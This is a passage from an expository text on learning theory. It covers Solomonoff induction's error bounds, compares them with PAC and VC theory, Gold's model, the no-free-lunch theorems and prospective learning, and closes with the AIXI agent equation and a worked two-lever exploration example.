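| Bits observed | Loss of the coin hypothesis | Largest possible loss of M | Extra loss per bit |
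|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46.9 | 66.9 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 469.0 | 489.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 468,996 | 469,016 | 0.00002 |

The same inequality can be expressed in terms of betting. Suppose a gambler divides her whole fortune between 0 and 1 before each bit, in proportion to the probabilities she gives them, and gets back double what she placed on the right one. After 100 bits of a deterministic sequence, a gambler who knew the rule has multiplied her money by 2^100. If the rule has a 20-bit program, a gambler who used M has multiplied hers by at least 2^80. The first gambler is at most 2^20, or about a million, times richer than the second, and this limit holds however long the sequence continues.

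As with any mixture, none of this requires ν to be true, and the guarantee is only relative to the hypotheses in the class. In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi considers the universal prior important because it can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions. But a constant of 20 bits matters a great deal to an agent that has seen only 30 bits.

### The convergence theorem of 1978

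In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his predictions approach the true probabilities. Let μ be the environment that generates the bits. The theorem compares the probability that μ gives to a 1 with the probability that the universal prior gives to it, squares the difference, and adds up the squares over the whole future:

E Σ ( M′(1 | past) − μ(1 | past) )² < ½ ln(1/w).

Here M′ is the normalized universal prior, and w is a positive constant such that M′(x) is greater than w μ(x) for every x. E is the average over all sequences μ might generate, weighted by their probability under μ. In Solomonoff's statement, μ must be a computable probability measure on sequences of bits. It need not be i.i.d., and its behaviour may change any number of times as long as a program describes the changes. If K is the length of the shortest program for μ, then ln(1/w) is approximately K ln 2, and the bound is about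 0.35 K. For a source with a 20-bit program, the bound is about 6.93.

The theorem follows from the regret bound. If the data come from μ, the average regret at each step, measured with natural logarithms, is at least twice the squared difference between the two probabilities. The total average regret is at most ln(1/w), so the sum of the squared differences is at most ln(1/w)/2.

Péter Gács later proved the theorem for the unnormalized semimeasure M, with a larger constant, and Marcus Hutter extended it to alphabets of any finite size.

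Gács and Vitányi illustrate the theorem with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The probability that the universal prior assigns to the correct next bit converges to 1 on the even-numbered bits and to 1/2 on the odd-numbered bits. The agent needs only the sequence itself, with no advance information that it has two parts or that one of them comes from π.

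A finite sum of squares also limits how often large errors occur. With a total of 6.93, the expected number of steps on which the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1 is below 693, even over infinitely many steps.

Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, applies such guarantees to a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with four white and two black, and uses a deterministic rule to choose which one to roll. A player bets three dollars on a colour and receives five if it comes up. Someone who knew the rule would be right two times in three and gain a third of a dollar per round on average. A player who always bets on the colour to which M assigns the higher probability is guaranteed a positive expected profit after about 330 × K ln 2 rounds, apart from a constant. If the description of the game is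 20 bits long (K = 20), that is about 4,600 rounds. This is an upper limit, so the player may well be ahead much sooner.

Solomonoff contrasts his constant bound with conventional statistics, where the total squared error grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. The usual models have parameters with infinitely many digits, which no finite amount of data can determine exactly. Logarithmic growth is slow, however. On a fair coin, the total squared error of Laplace's rule after n tosses is roughly a quarter of ln n, which takes more than a trillion tosses to pass 6.93. The main gain from the universal prior is therefore the range of sources it can learn, rather than its speed on simple ones. It learns coins, alternation and the digits of π from the same starting point, while Laplace's rule learns only coins.

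The theorem gives no bound for incomputable sources, such as a coin whose bias is not a computable number. The regret bound still helps there, because Laplace's rule is a computable predictor and M's total loss is therefore at most a constant number of bits greater than that of Laplace's rule, whatever the bias.

### What convergence does not guarantee

The theorem is about averages over the sequences that μ might produce. It implies that the predictions converge with probability 1, so they may still fail to converge on a set of sequences whose total probability is zero. A stronger result would be convergence on every sequence that is random under μ, meaning that it passes every statistical test a computer could apply. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences*, constructed a semimeasure that achieves this, but it is not universal.

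The theorem also does not determine when the errors occur. Solomonoff wrote that the error on individual bits must fall faster than 1/n, but as Gács and Vitányi note, this requires the error to fall smoothly. Otherwise, the sum can stay finite while large errors recur at ever longer intervals. For example, if the squared error were 1/k² at step 2^k for each positive integer k and zero at all other steps, the total would be about 1.64. Yet at step 1,048,576 (k = 20), the squared error would be 1/400, far more than 1/n, which is about one in a million.

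Solomonoff considered a case of this kind, in which a system answers questions about algebra until it makes hardly any mistakes and is then asked about linguistics. It will start to make mistakes again. He explained that a source able to answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that answers only algebra questions, so the bound on the total error is larger. The theorem therefore still holds, but it doesn't protect someone who is relying on the system when the subject changes. The agent also cannot calculate the bound in advance, because it doesn't know K.

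Good predictions also don't reveal which program is producing the data. Suppose a 20-bit program and a 50-bit program print the same endless sequence by different means. Each new bit of data multiplies both programs' probabilities by the same factor, so the shorter one always remains 2^30 (about a billion) times as probable as the longer. If the longer program describes the real mechanism, no amount of data will lead the agent to prefer it.

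### Changing the machine

Program length depends on the machine, and so do Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior. The invariance theorem limits how much. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can run every program, there is a fixed string r that makes U imitate V, much as an interpreter lets a computer run programs written in another language. If p is a program for x on V, then r followed by p is a program for x on U. Therefore

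K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |r|.

The same argument with the machines exchanged gives a bound in the other direction, and neither constant depends on x. Zvonkin and Levin credit the theorem to Kolmogorov and Solomonoff. Kolmogorov regarded it as the basic discovery of the subject because it made complexity "almost invariant".

The same argument applied to the priors gives M_U(x) ≥ 2^−|r| M_V(x). Each universal prior dominates the other, and an agent that uses M_U loses at most |r| bits more, over all time, than one that uses M_V. When a computable source generates the data, both agents' predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and so to each other.

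The constant can be large. With an interpreter of 1,000 bits, the choice of machine can change the complexity of a string by 1,000 bits. That is 0.1% of the complexity of a random million-bit string, but it could be ten times the length of a 100-bit string. Sterkenburg points out that for two machines fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per bit vanishes as the sequence grows, but someone who picks the machines after the string is fixed can make the difference as large as they like. He also cites a result that for any two universal predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge.

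Solomonoff came to see the prior's dependence on the choice of machine as useful. A researcher who already knows something about a subject can choose a machine on which the important concepts have short names, which shortens the programs for plausible hypotheses and reduces the expected error. On this view, the choice of machine encodes the agent's background knowledge. The theory therefore needs some background knowledge, or a substitute for it, before anyone can apply it, and researchers still dispute whether that is a fault.

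### Occam and Epicurus

Hutter sums up the theory on the first page of his slides as "Universal Induction = Ockham + Epicur + Bayes". The universal prior follows Epicurus by keeping every program whose output agrees with the record, and Ockham by giving shorter programs more weight, so that a 20-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that Kolmogorov complexity accommodates both principles. By their account, the two had been opposed because Ockham advised discarding every theory but the simplest.

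Solomonoff's starting point was closer to Ockham. His 1960 report combined Bayesian statistics with the idea that sequences with short descriptions are more probable. Some of his early formulas also kept every theory by summing over all descriptions, but he did not connect this to Epicurus. Sterkenburg traces that reference to a 1992 paper by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Gács and Vitányi find a third old principle in the formula, Laplace's rule that alternatives should get equal probability when there is no reason to prefer one, because all programs of the same length get the same weight.

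Simplicity has a narrower meaning in this theory than in ordinary speech, because it depends only on the length of the program. A 20-bit program that takes a billion years to print its next digit is simpler than a 30-bit program that prints the same digit at once. Philosophers dispute whether this preference for shorter programs is a version of Ockham's razor, and whether it explains the theory's success.

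For programs that print a fixed output, Bayes' rule eliminates those that the record contradicts and leaves the relative weights of the rest unchanged. Suppose a 20-bit program and a 30-bit program both print the first thousand bits of a record correctly but disagree about the next one. Considering only these two, the agent gives the shorter program's bit a probability of 1,024/1,025. If the other bit appears, Bayes' rule eliminates the shorter program, and the next prediction depends only on the longer one, which was in the mixture from the start.

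## Statistical learning theory and how its problem differs, from 1967

Most of machine learning rests on another theory, which developed over the same decades as Solomonoff's. Its learner gets a batch of separate examples, all drawn at random from the same source, and has to do well on further examples from that source, whereas Solomonoff's learner follows one growing sequence. The assumption about how examples are drawn is strong, but it lets users calculate in advance how many examples are enough, which a user of the universal prior can never do.

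### Learning from random draws

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine could learn to recognize from examples in a reasonable number of steps. In his model, the examples come from a probability distribution that the learner need not know anything about, but the learner must be tested on examples from the same distribution.

Valiant illustrates this with an urn that holds a huge number of marbles of S different types. Whatever the proportions of the types, 2 × 100 × (S + ln 100) draws give a probability above 99% of getting a sample whose types account for at least 99% of the marbles. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws. The sample may miss some types, but those would rarely appear in later draws from the same urn.

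A hypothesis in this theory is a rule that gives each input a label, such as yes or no. Its training error is the fraction of the training examples it mislabels. Its test error is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same distribution. A class of rules is learnable if, for any ε and δ above zero, some number of examples is enough for the learner to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule with a test error of at most ε. The same number must work for every rule in the class and every distribution. This is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, where δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately".

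*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives an example that defines a man as of medium build if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and is between 5'4" and 6'0" tall. The learner doesn't know these four limits. It is given the weights and heights of randomly chosen men, each labelled as medium build or not, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the men of medium build in the sample. This rectangle always lies inside the one defined by the true limits, so the learner misclassifies only men who fall between the two.

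To bound that gap, mark off a strip along each side of the true rectangle, wide enough that a random man falls into it with probability ε/4. If every strip contains at least one man from the sample, the gap lies within the strips and the test error is at most ε. All m men miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε/4)^m, so the chance that some strip is empty is at most four times that, which is less than 4e^(−εm/4). This is no more than δ once

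m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

A sample of 176 men is enough for a test error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption twice. Multiplying the m probabilities requires the draws to be independent, and the conclusion about new men requires them to come from the same distribution as those in the sample.

Valiant also wanted learning to be fast, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a power of the problem's size. He pointed out that cryptography probably makes this impossible for many simple rules. A cipher would not be secure if a spy could learn it from examples of its output, so good ciphers are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to learn. Solomonoff's theory ignores how much computation is needed, so this obstacle does not arise in it.

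### The VC dimension

The rectangle proof depends on the shape of the rules. A general bound needs a measure of how flexible a class of rules is, because a flexible class can fit a sample by luck. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin flips, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets all ten right. That person has zero training error but still has a test error of 1/2.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, working in Moscow, found the right measure, the VC dimension, and published their main theorem in 1971. A class of rules shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some rule in the class produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, a class might contain every rule that labels numbers yes inside one interval of the number line and no outside it. This class shatters any two points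 but no set of three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so its VC dimension is 2. For rectangles like those in the medium-build example, the VC dimension is 4.

Blumer and colleagues proved that a class is learnable in this sense if and only if its VC dimension d is finite. Any method that always picks a rule in the class with zero training error then succeeds with

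m = max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples. With d = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 2,248, nearly thirteen times what the special argument for rectangles required. It is typical of these bounds that they are safe and far from tight.

If a class of rules has infinite VC dimension, no fixed number of examples is enough for every rule and every distribution. The class of all computable rules has infinite VC dimension, since a program can contain a table with any finite list of labels. Solomonoff's predictor still learns such rules because its guarantee doesn't require a single error bound for the whole class. Its bound grows with the length of the program for the true source.

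Blumer and colleagues similarly show that a learner can handle convex polygons, which have infinite VC dimension, if the sample may grow with the number of sides. They also show that a learner succeeds if it can efficiently find a rule that fits the sample and is sufficiently shorter than the sample. The counting behind such results is simple. In a code where no program is the beginning of another, there are at most 2^20 programs of up to 20 bits. A program with a test error above 10% fits m random examples with probability below 0.9^m. With 169 examples, the chance that any of these programs with so high an error fits them all is under 5%. So a preference for short programs works here too, and the number of examples again grows in proportion to program length.

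### Gold's identification in the limit

E. Mark Gold studied learning without using probabilities. His best-known paper appeared in 1967. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) dates Gold's definition to 1964 and describes it as a popular model of learning until Valiant's replaced it.

Gold's learner knows a class of possible languages, each a set of strings, and has to work out which one its strings come from. It receives the strings one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every string in the language eventually appears. After each string it names a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same correct language, however the strings are ordered.

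Even a simple class of languages can be impossible to learn in this sense. Suppose the class contains {a}, {a, aa} and so on for every finite length, along with the infinite language of all strings of a's. An opponent repeats "a" until the learner names {a}, then adds "aa" and repeats both until the learner names {a, aa}, and so on. If the learner never names the current finite language, it fails on that language. If it always does so eventually, the opponent presents the whole infinite language while the learner changes its answer infinitely often, so it fails on the infinite language. As in Putnam's proof, the opponent chooses the data based on the learner's behaviour.

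The task becomes much easier if the learner is also told which strings are not in the language. It can then apply Putnam's hypothetico-deductive method to a list of candidate languages, always naming the first that fits the examples so far, provided that a computer can check membership in each language. But it never knows whether it has reached the right answer. Shafer presents the limits of Gold's definition as a motivation for PAC learning. A PAC learner may be slightly wrong and may occasionally fail, and its examples are drawn at random, whereas Gold's learner must succeed even when they arrive in the least helpful order. These looser requirements make it possible to tell the user in advance how many examples are enough.

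### The two problems compared

| | PAC learning and VC theory | Solomonoff induction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Separate labelled examples, each an independent draw from one distribution | One sequence, which never restarts |
| Success | With high probability, a rule with low error on new draws | Predictions that approach the true probabilities, or a total loss close to that of any hypothesis in the class |
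| Assumption | The draws are i.i.d. | For convergence, a computable source; for the regret bound, none |
| Order and time | Irrelevant, since shuffling the examples changes nothing | Any prediction may depend on the order of the data and on the step number |
| Effect of the learner's actions | None on later examples | None for a pure predictor, but a history can include actions |
| Hypothesis class | Restricted to a finite VC dimension | Everything a program can express |

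Neither problem is a special case of the other. Independent draws from a computable distribution form a computable source, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem covers them. But the PAC guarantee also holds for distributions that no program can describe, or that only an enormous program could. The difference matters for a task such as recognizing faces, where the labels may follow a fairly simple rule but the distribution of photographs reflects the whole visible world.

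The entry on actions also needs a qualification, because Valiant's learner can question an oracle, which might be a human expert, and so has some choice over what it learns. But its questions don't affect which examples it later receives from nature.

### A rule that flips every thousand steps

Suppose each input is a fair coin flip. The label equals the input for the first 1,000 steps and is its opposite for the next 1,000, and the two rules keep alternating.

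If 10,000 of these pairs are shuffled and given to a learner without their step numbers, each of the four possible pairs (0 with 0, 0 with 1, 1 with 0 and 1 with 1) turns up about 2,500 times. Only four rules are available: copy the input, flip it, always answer 0 and always answer 1. Each is wrong about half the time. The learner can't do better because shuffling removed the order of the pairs, which was the only information that could have helped. The PAC guarantee still holds, because training error and test error are both about 1/2.

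A predictor that sees the pairs in order can do much better, even without being given the period. It could predict that each label relates to its input as the previous one did, and would then be wrong only at each switch. The universal predictor also learns when the switches come. At step 1,001 it will probably predict that copying continues, because nothing in the record indicates a change and "always copy" is the shorter program. After a few switches, the programs that switch every 1,000 steps have the most weight among those that still fit. If the source, including the coin flips, has a 60-bit program, the regret bound implies that the expected number of labels to which this predictor gives a probability of a half or less is at most 60 over the infinite sequence.

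| Predictor | Wrong labels in 10,000 steps | Wrong labels in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to shuffled pairs | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |
| Assumes the last relation still holds | 9 | 999 |
| Universal predictor, 60-bit source | at most 60 expected | at most 60 expected |

For the first 10,000 steps the crude method has the better guarantee. The advantage of learning the period appears only over a long run.

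The step number can be kept as an input, which makes the label a fixed function of the input. But the training examples then all come from early steps and the test examples from later ones, so they are not i.i.d. draws from one distribution. A learner that stores a separate answer for each step fits the past perfectly but cannot predict step 10,001. Success depends on whether the learner favours rules that repeat, which the VC bound does not address.

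### No free lunch

Every learner has to favour some rules over others. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise. In a simple version, there are 2m equally likely inputs, and a learner has seen the labels of at most m of them. If all labellings are equally probable, the unseen labels are fair coin flips whatever the learner has seen, so any method gets half of them wrong on average. At least half the inputs are unseen, so the average error over all inputs is at least 1/4. Some labelling must be at least as bad as this average, so for every learner there is a labelling on which its expected error is at least 1/4, even though a rule with no errors exists.

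David Wolpert's 1996 version of the no-free-lunch theorem counts only the error on unseen inputs. Every learner's average error over all labellings is then the same, even for a learner that picks the rule that fits the data worst. Sterkenburg takes the basic lesson to be that each learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, called inductive biases, which help in some circumstances and hurt in others.

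Universal induction does not break this rule, even though it is claimed to learn from any data. The theorems average over all labellings with equal weight, and under that prior, as the earlier example of thousand-bit strings showed, an agent learns nothing from any record. Each sequence then comes from fair coin flips, and the computable sequences have a total probability of zero. Solomonoff's predictor does no better than any other on such data. Its convergence theorem covers only computable sources, and Sterkenburg counts computability as an inductive assumption like any other, although a very broad one. Calling the predictor universal would require assuming that nature only ever produces computable sequences, which he finds hard to evaluate.

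A second bias, which matters more in practice, is that the universal prior favours short programs. This affects an agent's predictions when it has limited data. For example, if the true source endlessly repeats one string of a thousand random-looking bits, the predictor will get about half of the first thousand bits wrong.

The regret bound still holds because it only compares the predictor with other predictors. When the data are fair coin flips, no method has an expected loss below one bit per step. The universal predictor's total loss exceeds this minimum by at most a constant number of bits, so no competitor's expected total loss can be lower by more than that constant. Sterkenburg notes that free lunches can exist if the standard of success is weak enough.

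### Prediction with expert advice

A branch of learning theory uses this relative standard. In prediction with expert advice, the learner sees the forecasts of N experts before each round and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. This requires no assumptions about the data. For log loss, a Bayesian mixture with one hypothesis per expert achieves this, by the regret bound.

The results differ when the learner must make a single guess each round and is scored by its number of mistakes. If some expert is always right, the learner can follow the majority of the experts who have not yet been wrong. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of the remaining experts, so with a thousand experts the learner makes at most nine mistakes. If no expert is perfect, an opponent who can predict the learner's guesses can choose outcomes that make every guess wrong. But if one expert always answers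 0 and another always answers 1, one of them is right in at least half the rounds.

The learner can solve this problem by following an expert picked at random, with weights that shrink as an expert's mistakes add up. With a suitable rate of shrinking, its expected number of mistakes over T rounds exceeds that of the best of the N experts by at most √(T ln N / 2). For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 186 extra mistakes, or less than 2% of the rounds. The excess grows with the square root of T, whereas under log loss it stays below a constant.

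These bounds require a list of experts with positive weights. Without one, a learner facing an opponent can keep making mistakes forever, even when the class of rules is very simple. For example, the rules that label a number positive if it is above some threshold between 0 and 1 have a VC dimension of only 1, so they are easy to learn from random draws. But an opponent can start at 1/2, tell the learner that its answer was wrong, and move to the middle of whichever half still contains possible thresholds. The opponent can repeat this step forever, making the learner wrong every time.

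### Learning whenever learning is possible

Real data usually lie somewhere between random draws and examples chosen by a hostile opponent. Steve Hanneke, a learning theorist at Purdue University, looked for the weakest assumption that still permits learning. In his *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible* (2017), the inputs can come from any random process, and the labels are a fixed but unknown function of the inputs. A process allows universal learning if some learner's average error goes to zero whatever that function is. An optimistically universal learner succeeds on every process that allows universal learning, which is the kind of guarantee Reichenbach wanted for induction.

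No such learner exists if it must fix its rule after training, except when the set of possible inputs is small in a technical sense. Hanneke constructed one that keeps adjusting its rule to new inputs without seeing their labels. He also proved that no statistical test can reliably decide whether a given process allows learning, so learnability has to be assumed.

The case closest to sequence prediction, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, stayed open, and Hanneke offered prizes of $5,000 and $1,000 for its two main questions. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, answered both. Learning is possible exactly when, for every division of the input space into a countable number of regions, the number of regions the inputs have visited grows more slowly than the number of steps. The learner that succeeds is a slightly modified version of a familiar method, which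 copies the label of the most similar past input. The ordinary method fails because a few bad examples can make an unlimited number of later predictions wrong, so Blanchard's version deletes each past example after it has been used twice.

In *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes*, Hanneke and Wang (2025) then gave the corresponding conditions for problems with two labels where the learner needs to succeed only on a chosen class of functions.

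This theory does not cover the flipping labels, because the same input gets different labels at different times. Adding the step number to the input makes the label a fixed function again, but the inputs then violate Blanchard's condition, because with one region for each step, the sequence enters a new region every time. So no learner can learn every function of the step number and the input. A learner has to favour some of these functions, and the universal prior is one way to do that.

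*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea much like the universal prior to the inputs in this theory. The learner has a simulator, a program that produces sample sequences of inputs resembling the real ones. In the threshold example, suppose the simulator showed the learner all of the opponent's T points in advance. Only T + 1 labellings of those points fit a threshold, so a learner that predicted each label by majority vote among the labellings still consistent with the labels seen so far would make at most about log₂ T mistakes.

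A learner that does not know the process that generates the inputs can use a universal simulator, which dominates every process that a computer can sample within a given polynomial time limit. A single algorithm then learns any class of finite VC dimension on all these processes, with an average error that goes to zero at a rate that depends on the length of the shortest fast program for the process. The result is restrictive because the labels must come from a function in the class that was fixed before the inputs, which again excludes the flipping labels, and because the running time grows roughly as T to the power of the VC dimension. But it does not require the inputs to be independent, an assumption that most of the theory since Valiant had relied on.

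### Prospective learning

The Future Learning Collective (2022) conjectured in *Prospective Learning* that some sequences of tasks are learnable only by a learner that expects the rule itself to change. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) developed this into a theory in a later paper, also called *Prospective Learning*. Their learner takes the data up to the present and returns a series of rules, one for every future step. Its error is the long-run average over all future data.

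Their simplest example is a biased coin that lands 1 with probability 0.2 on odd steps and 0.8 on even steps. A learner that ignores time sees about as many 1s as 0s, so it is wrong about half the time. A learner that keeps separate rules for odd and even steps reduces its error to 20%, the lowest possible.

De Silva and colleagues proved that, for a finite family of processes, a learner can approach the lowest possible error by picking the series of rules that best fits the past. It is enough that some countable class of such series comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on each process. This condition is a weaker form of realizability, and someone still has to choose the class.

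One of their experiments closely resembles the example with the flipping labels. The inputs are positive or negative numbers, the label is the sign of the input, and the labels reverse every 20 steps. A neural network given both the input and the step number approached zero error on future data. Three standard methods that were not given the step number, including two that update the network as new data arrive, did not achieve a low error.

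The comparison favours the new method in two ways. The researchers measured error by freezing each learner at a given moment and testing it on everything that followed, so the methods that rely on updating could not continue to update. They also encoded the step number as a set of waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 steps and so on, which suits a rule that repeats, so the network did not have to learn to look for periodic rules. On real images, adding the encoding directly to the pictures instead of at a later layer of the network raised the error by almost 0.2.

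*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) introduces a prospective learner built on decision trees and a first foraging task. Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, extend the theory to learners whose decisions change the data. They give the example of a spam filter, which stops working once spammers adapt to it.

In a test by Bai and colleagues, an agent moves along a track of seven cells. Food appears alternately at two places on a fixed schedule and decays quickly, so the agent must set out before the next portion arrives. After 200 steps of random exploration, the prospective learner reached the best possible behaviour within about 20 more steps. Standard reinforcement learning methods, which learn from rewards by trial and error, never reached it unless the researchers gave them the time as an input, and then they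 needed far more data. The track is tiny and nothing on it happens by chance. The accompanying theorem covers only the limit of endless data, and the researchers leave open how fast the learner approaches that limit.

### Predicting only the labels

Solomonoff's theory has a corresponding weakness on ordinary classification. Suppose the sequence alternates between films and labels that mark each film as colour or not. The rule for the labels is short, but the 1978 convergence theorem bounds the error by the length of a program that generates both the films and the labels, and a program that generates realistic films would be enormous. If no computable source describes the films, the theorem does not apply.

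Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, reduced the problem to a simple case. The odd-numbered bits of a sequence are arbitrary, and each even-numbered bit repeats the one before. The universal predictor learns to predict the even bits, provided that it uses Solomonoff's normalization, which rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to one. More generally, if a computable rule correctly predicts certain bits of a sequence, the normalized predictor gives those bits a probability that approaches 1, however irregular the other bits are. This includes labels that are a computable function of arbitrary inputs.

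Without normalization the result fails, even for the repeated bits. On some sequences there are infinitely many points at which nearly all the remaining weight belongs to programs that never print another bit. The unnormalized predictor then gives a large share of its probability to the sequence ending, so its probability for the correct bit need not approach 1, although it does eventually rank the correct bit above the wrong one. Normalization, which Solomonoff and Levin had argued about, therefore matters for supervised learning. This surprised Lattimore and colleagues, because every earlier result they knew of held with or without it.

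The 2011 proof relied on an unpublished theorem that other mathematicians had communicated privately, and it gave no rate of convergence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version of that theorem, and proved convergence by another method that does give rates. But even for the repeated bits, the sum of the errors can be infinite, though the sum of their squares is always finite. Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on behave this way. For general patterns, their bound on the sum of squares grows exponentially with the length k of the program for the pattern. With k = 20, it includes a factor of 2^40, about a trillion. Nobody knows whether a much smaller bound is possible.

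For classification the bound is far better. If the program that assigns the labels also runs within a fixed computable time limit, the bound on the sum of squares grows only slightly faster than k³. The plain sum can still diverge, even when the correct label is always 0, but only for input sequences that no program can produce. Any computable source gives these sequences a total probability of zero.

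Bauwens and Kuznetsov also analyse a version of the universal prior that takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. A hypothesis gains or loses weight only through its predictions of the labels, and it doesn't have to describe the inputs. For a rule of k bits, the total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, whatever the inputs are. For a 20-bit rule, this is about 14 plus a constant. AIXI relies on the same construction, with the agent's actions as the inputs and its percepts as the labels.

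## AIXI: universal induction for an agent that acts, from 2000

Solomonoff's predictor observes a sequence that it cannot influence. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the theory to an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. He named the agent AIXI, after ξ (xi), his symbol for the mixture. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), Hutter pointed out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has defined those problems exactly. AIXI is a proposed definition of such problems, in which the agent must collect as much reward as it can, knowing only that some program describes its environment.

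### Actions as inputs

A hypothesis in AIXI's mixture is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) states that the only restriction on these hypotheses is that an action cannot change the probabilities of earlier percepts.

Bayes' rule works as before, except that a hypothesis's weight changes only according to the probabilities it assigned to the percepts. The agent's own actions are not evidence about which environment it is in. Picking up her own umbrella gives a woman no evidence of rain, but seeing her neighbours carry umbrellas gives her some, because they may have heard a forecast.

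In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) explains what goes wrong when an agent ignores this. Suppose two hypotheses agree about how the world responds, but one gives probability 0.9 to the agent pulling a lever and the other gives it 0.1. They start out equally probable, and the agent pulls the lever. If it treats its own action as evidence, the first hypothesis becomes nine times as probable as the second, although the agent has learned nothing about the world. If the agent also uses its expectations about itself to choose its next action, the error compounds. AIXI avoids the problem because its hypotheses don't assign probabilities to actions.

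### The AIXI equation

Let o₁r₁ be the first observation and reward, a₁ the first action, and so on. Hutter's mixture is

ξ(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ) = Σ 2^−|q|,

where the sum runs over every program q that prints exactly these percepts when it receives these actions. It is Solomonoff's sum with the actions as an extra input. Each program q is deterministic, but Veness and colleagues note that the formula is equivalent to a mixture that includes environments with chance.

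At step k of a life that lasts m steps, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ | a₁ … aₘ).

The maxima run over the actions aₖ to aₘ, and each sum runs over the percepts that could follow the action before it.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last factor is the weight of a complete history, which consists of the real past and one imagined future. Programs that contradict the real past add nothing to this weight, and this is how AIXI learns. The bracket adds up the rewards in the imagined future. Each sum averages over the percepts, which the agent cannot choose, and each maximum picks the best action at that point. "Arg max" means the agent takes the first action of the best plan. After the next real percept, it repeats the calculation.

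The weights don't need to be divided by the probability of the past, since that would change the value of every plan by the same factor. Rewards may be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. A user of the formula still has to choose the sets of actions and percepts, the universal machine and the lifetime m. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI is incomputable.

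### Two levers

A small example shows how the formula handles exploration. An agent can pull a left lever L or a right lever R. L gives a reward of 0.5 in both of two possible worlds. R gives no reward in world A, which has weight 0.8, and a reward of 1 in world B, which has weight 0.2.

If the agent always pulls L, it earns 0.5 per step. If it tries R first, it earns 0.2 on average on that step and finds out which world it is in. In world A it then goes back to L and earns 0.5 per step, and in world B it stays with R and earns 1. Its average for each remaining step is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. Over m steps, trying R first therefore earns 0.2 + 0.6(m − 1) on average.

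| Steps left | Always pull L | Try R first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 59.6 |

With more than four steps left, AIXI tries R. It needs no separate rule for exploring, because the calculation already includes the value of what the agent will learn. A plan fixed in advance could not benefit from that information. With five steps left, pulling R once and L four times is worth only 2.2, and pulling R five times is worth 1.0. The gain comes from choosing the second action after seeing the first reward, which is why the maxima and sums in the formula have to alternate.

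AIXI explores only where the information is likely to increase its reward, as *From AGI to ASI* points out, and stops once it is sure enough, whereas many practical learning agents receive a bonus for anything new. How much AIXI explores depends on its prior and on how far ahead it looks. If world B had a weight of 0.01, trying R would increase expected reward only with more than 99 steps left, and a prior that gives enough weight to disasters can stop AIXI from exploring at all. An agent that lives for a million steps but always plans three steps ahead expects a reward of 1.5 without R and 1.4 with it, so it never tries R.

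### Actions the agent never takes

Solomonoff's convergence theorem also holds for an agent that acts. Veness and colleagues show that, whatever actions the agent takes, the squared errors in its probabilities for all possible percepts, summed over the whole future, total at most K ln 2 on average. K is again the length of the shortest program for the true environment, so if that program is 20 bits long, the limit is about 13.9.

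This covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent takes. Suppose the short-sighted agent pulls L a million times. Both worlds give the same rewards for L, so the probability of world B is still 0.2. If the agent is in world B, it predicts each reward perfectly but earns half of what it could. Its belief about R is still its prior, and no theorem guarantees that this belief is close to the truth.

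Hutter concedes that no agent that acts can have a performance bound like the one for prediction. A predictor that guesses wrong can still do better on the next bit, but an agent may be unable to undo a bad action. For example, an agent might have to choose between two doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to nothing, with no way back. Programs of about the same length describe the two possible arrangements, and whichever door the agent chooses, it gets nothing in one of them.

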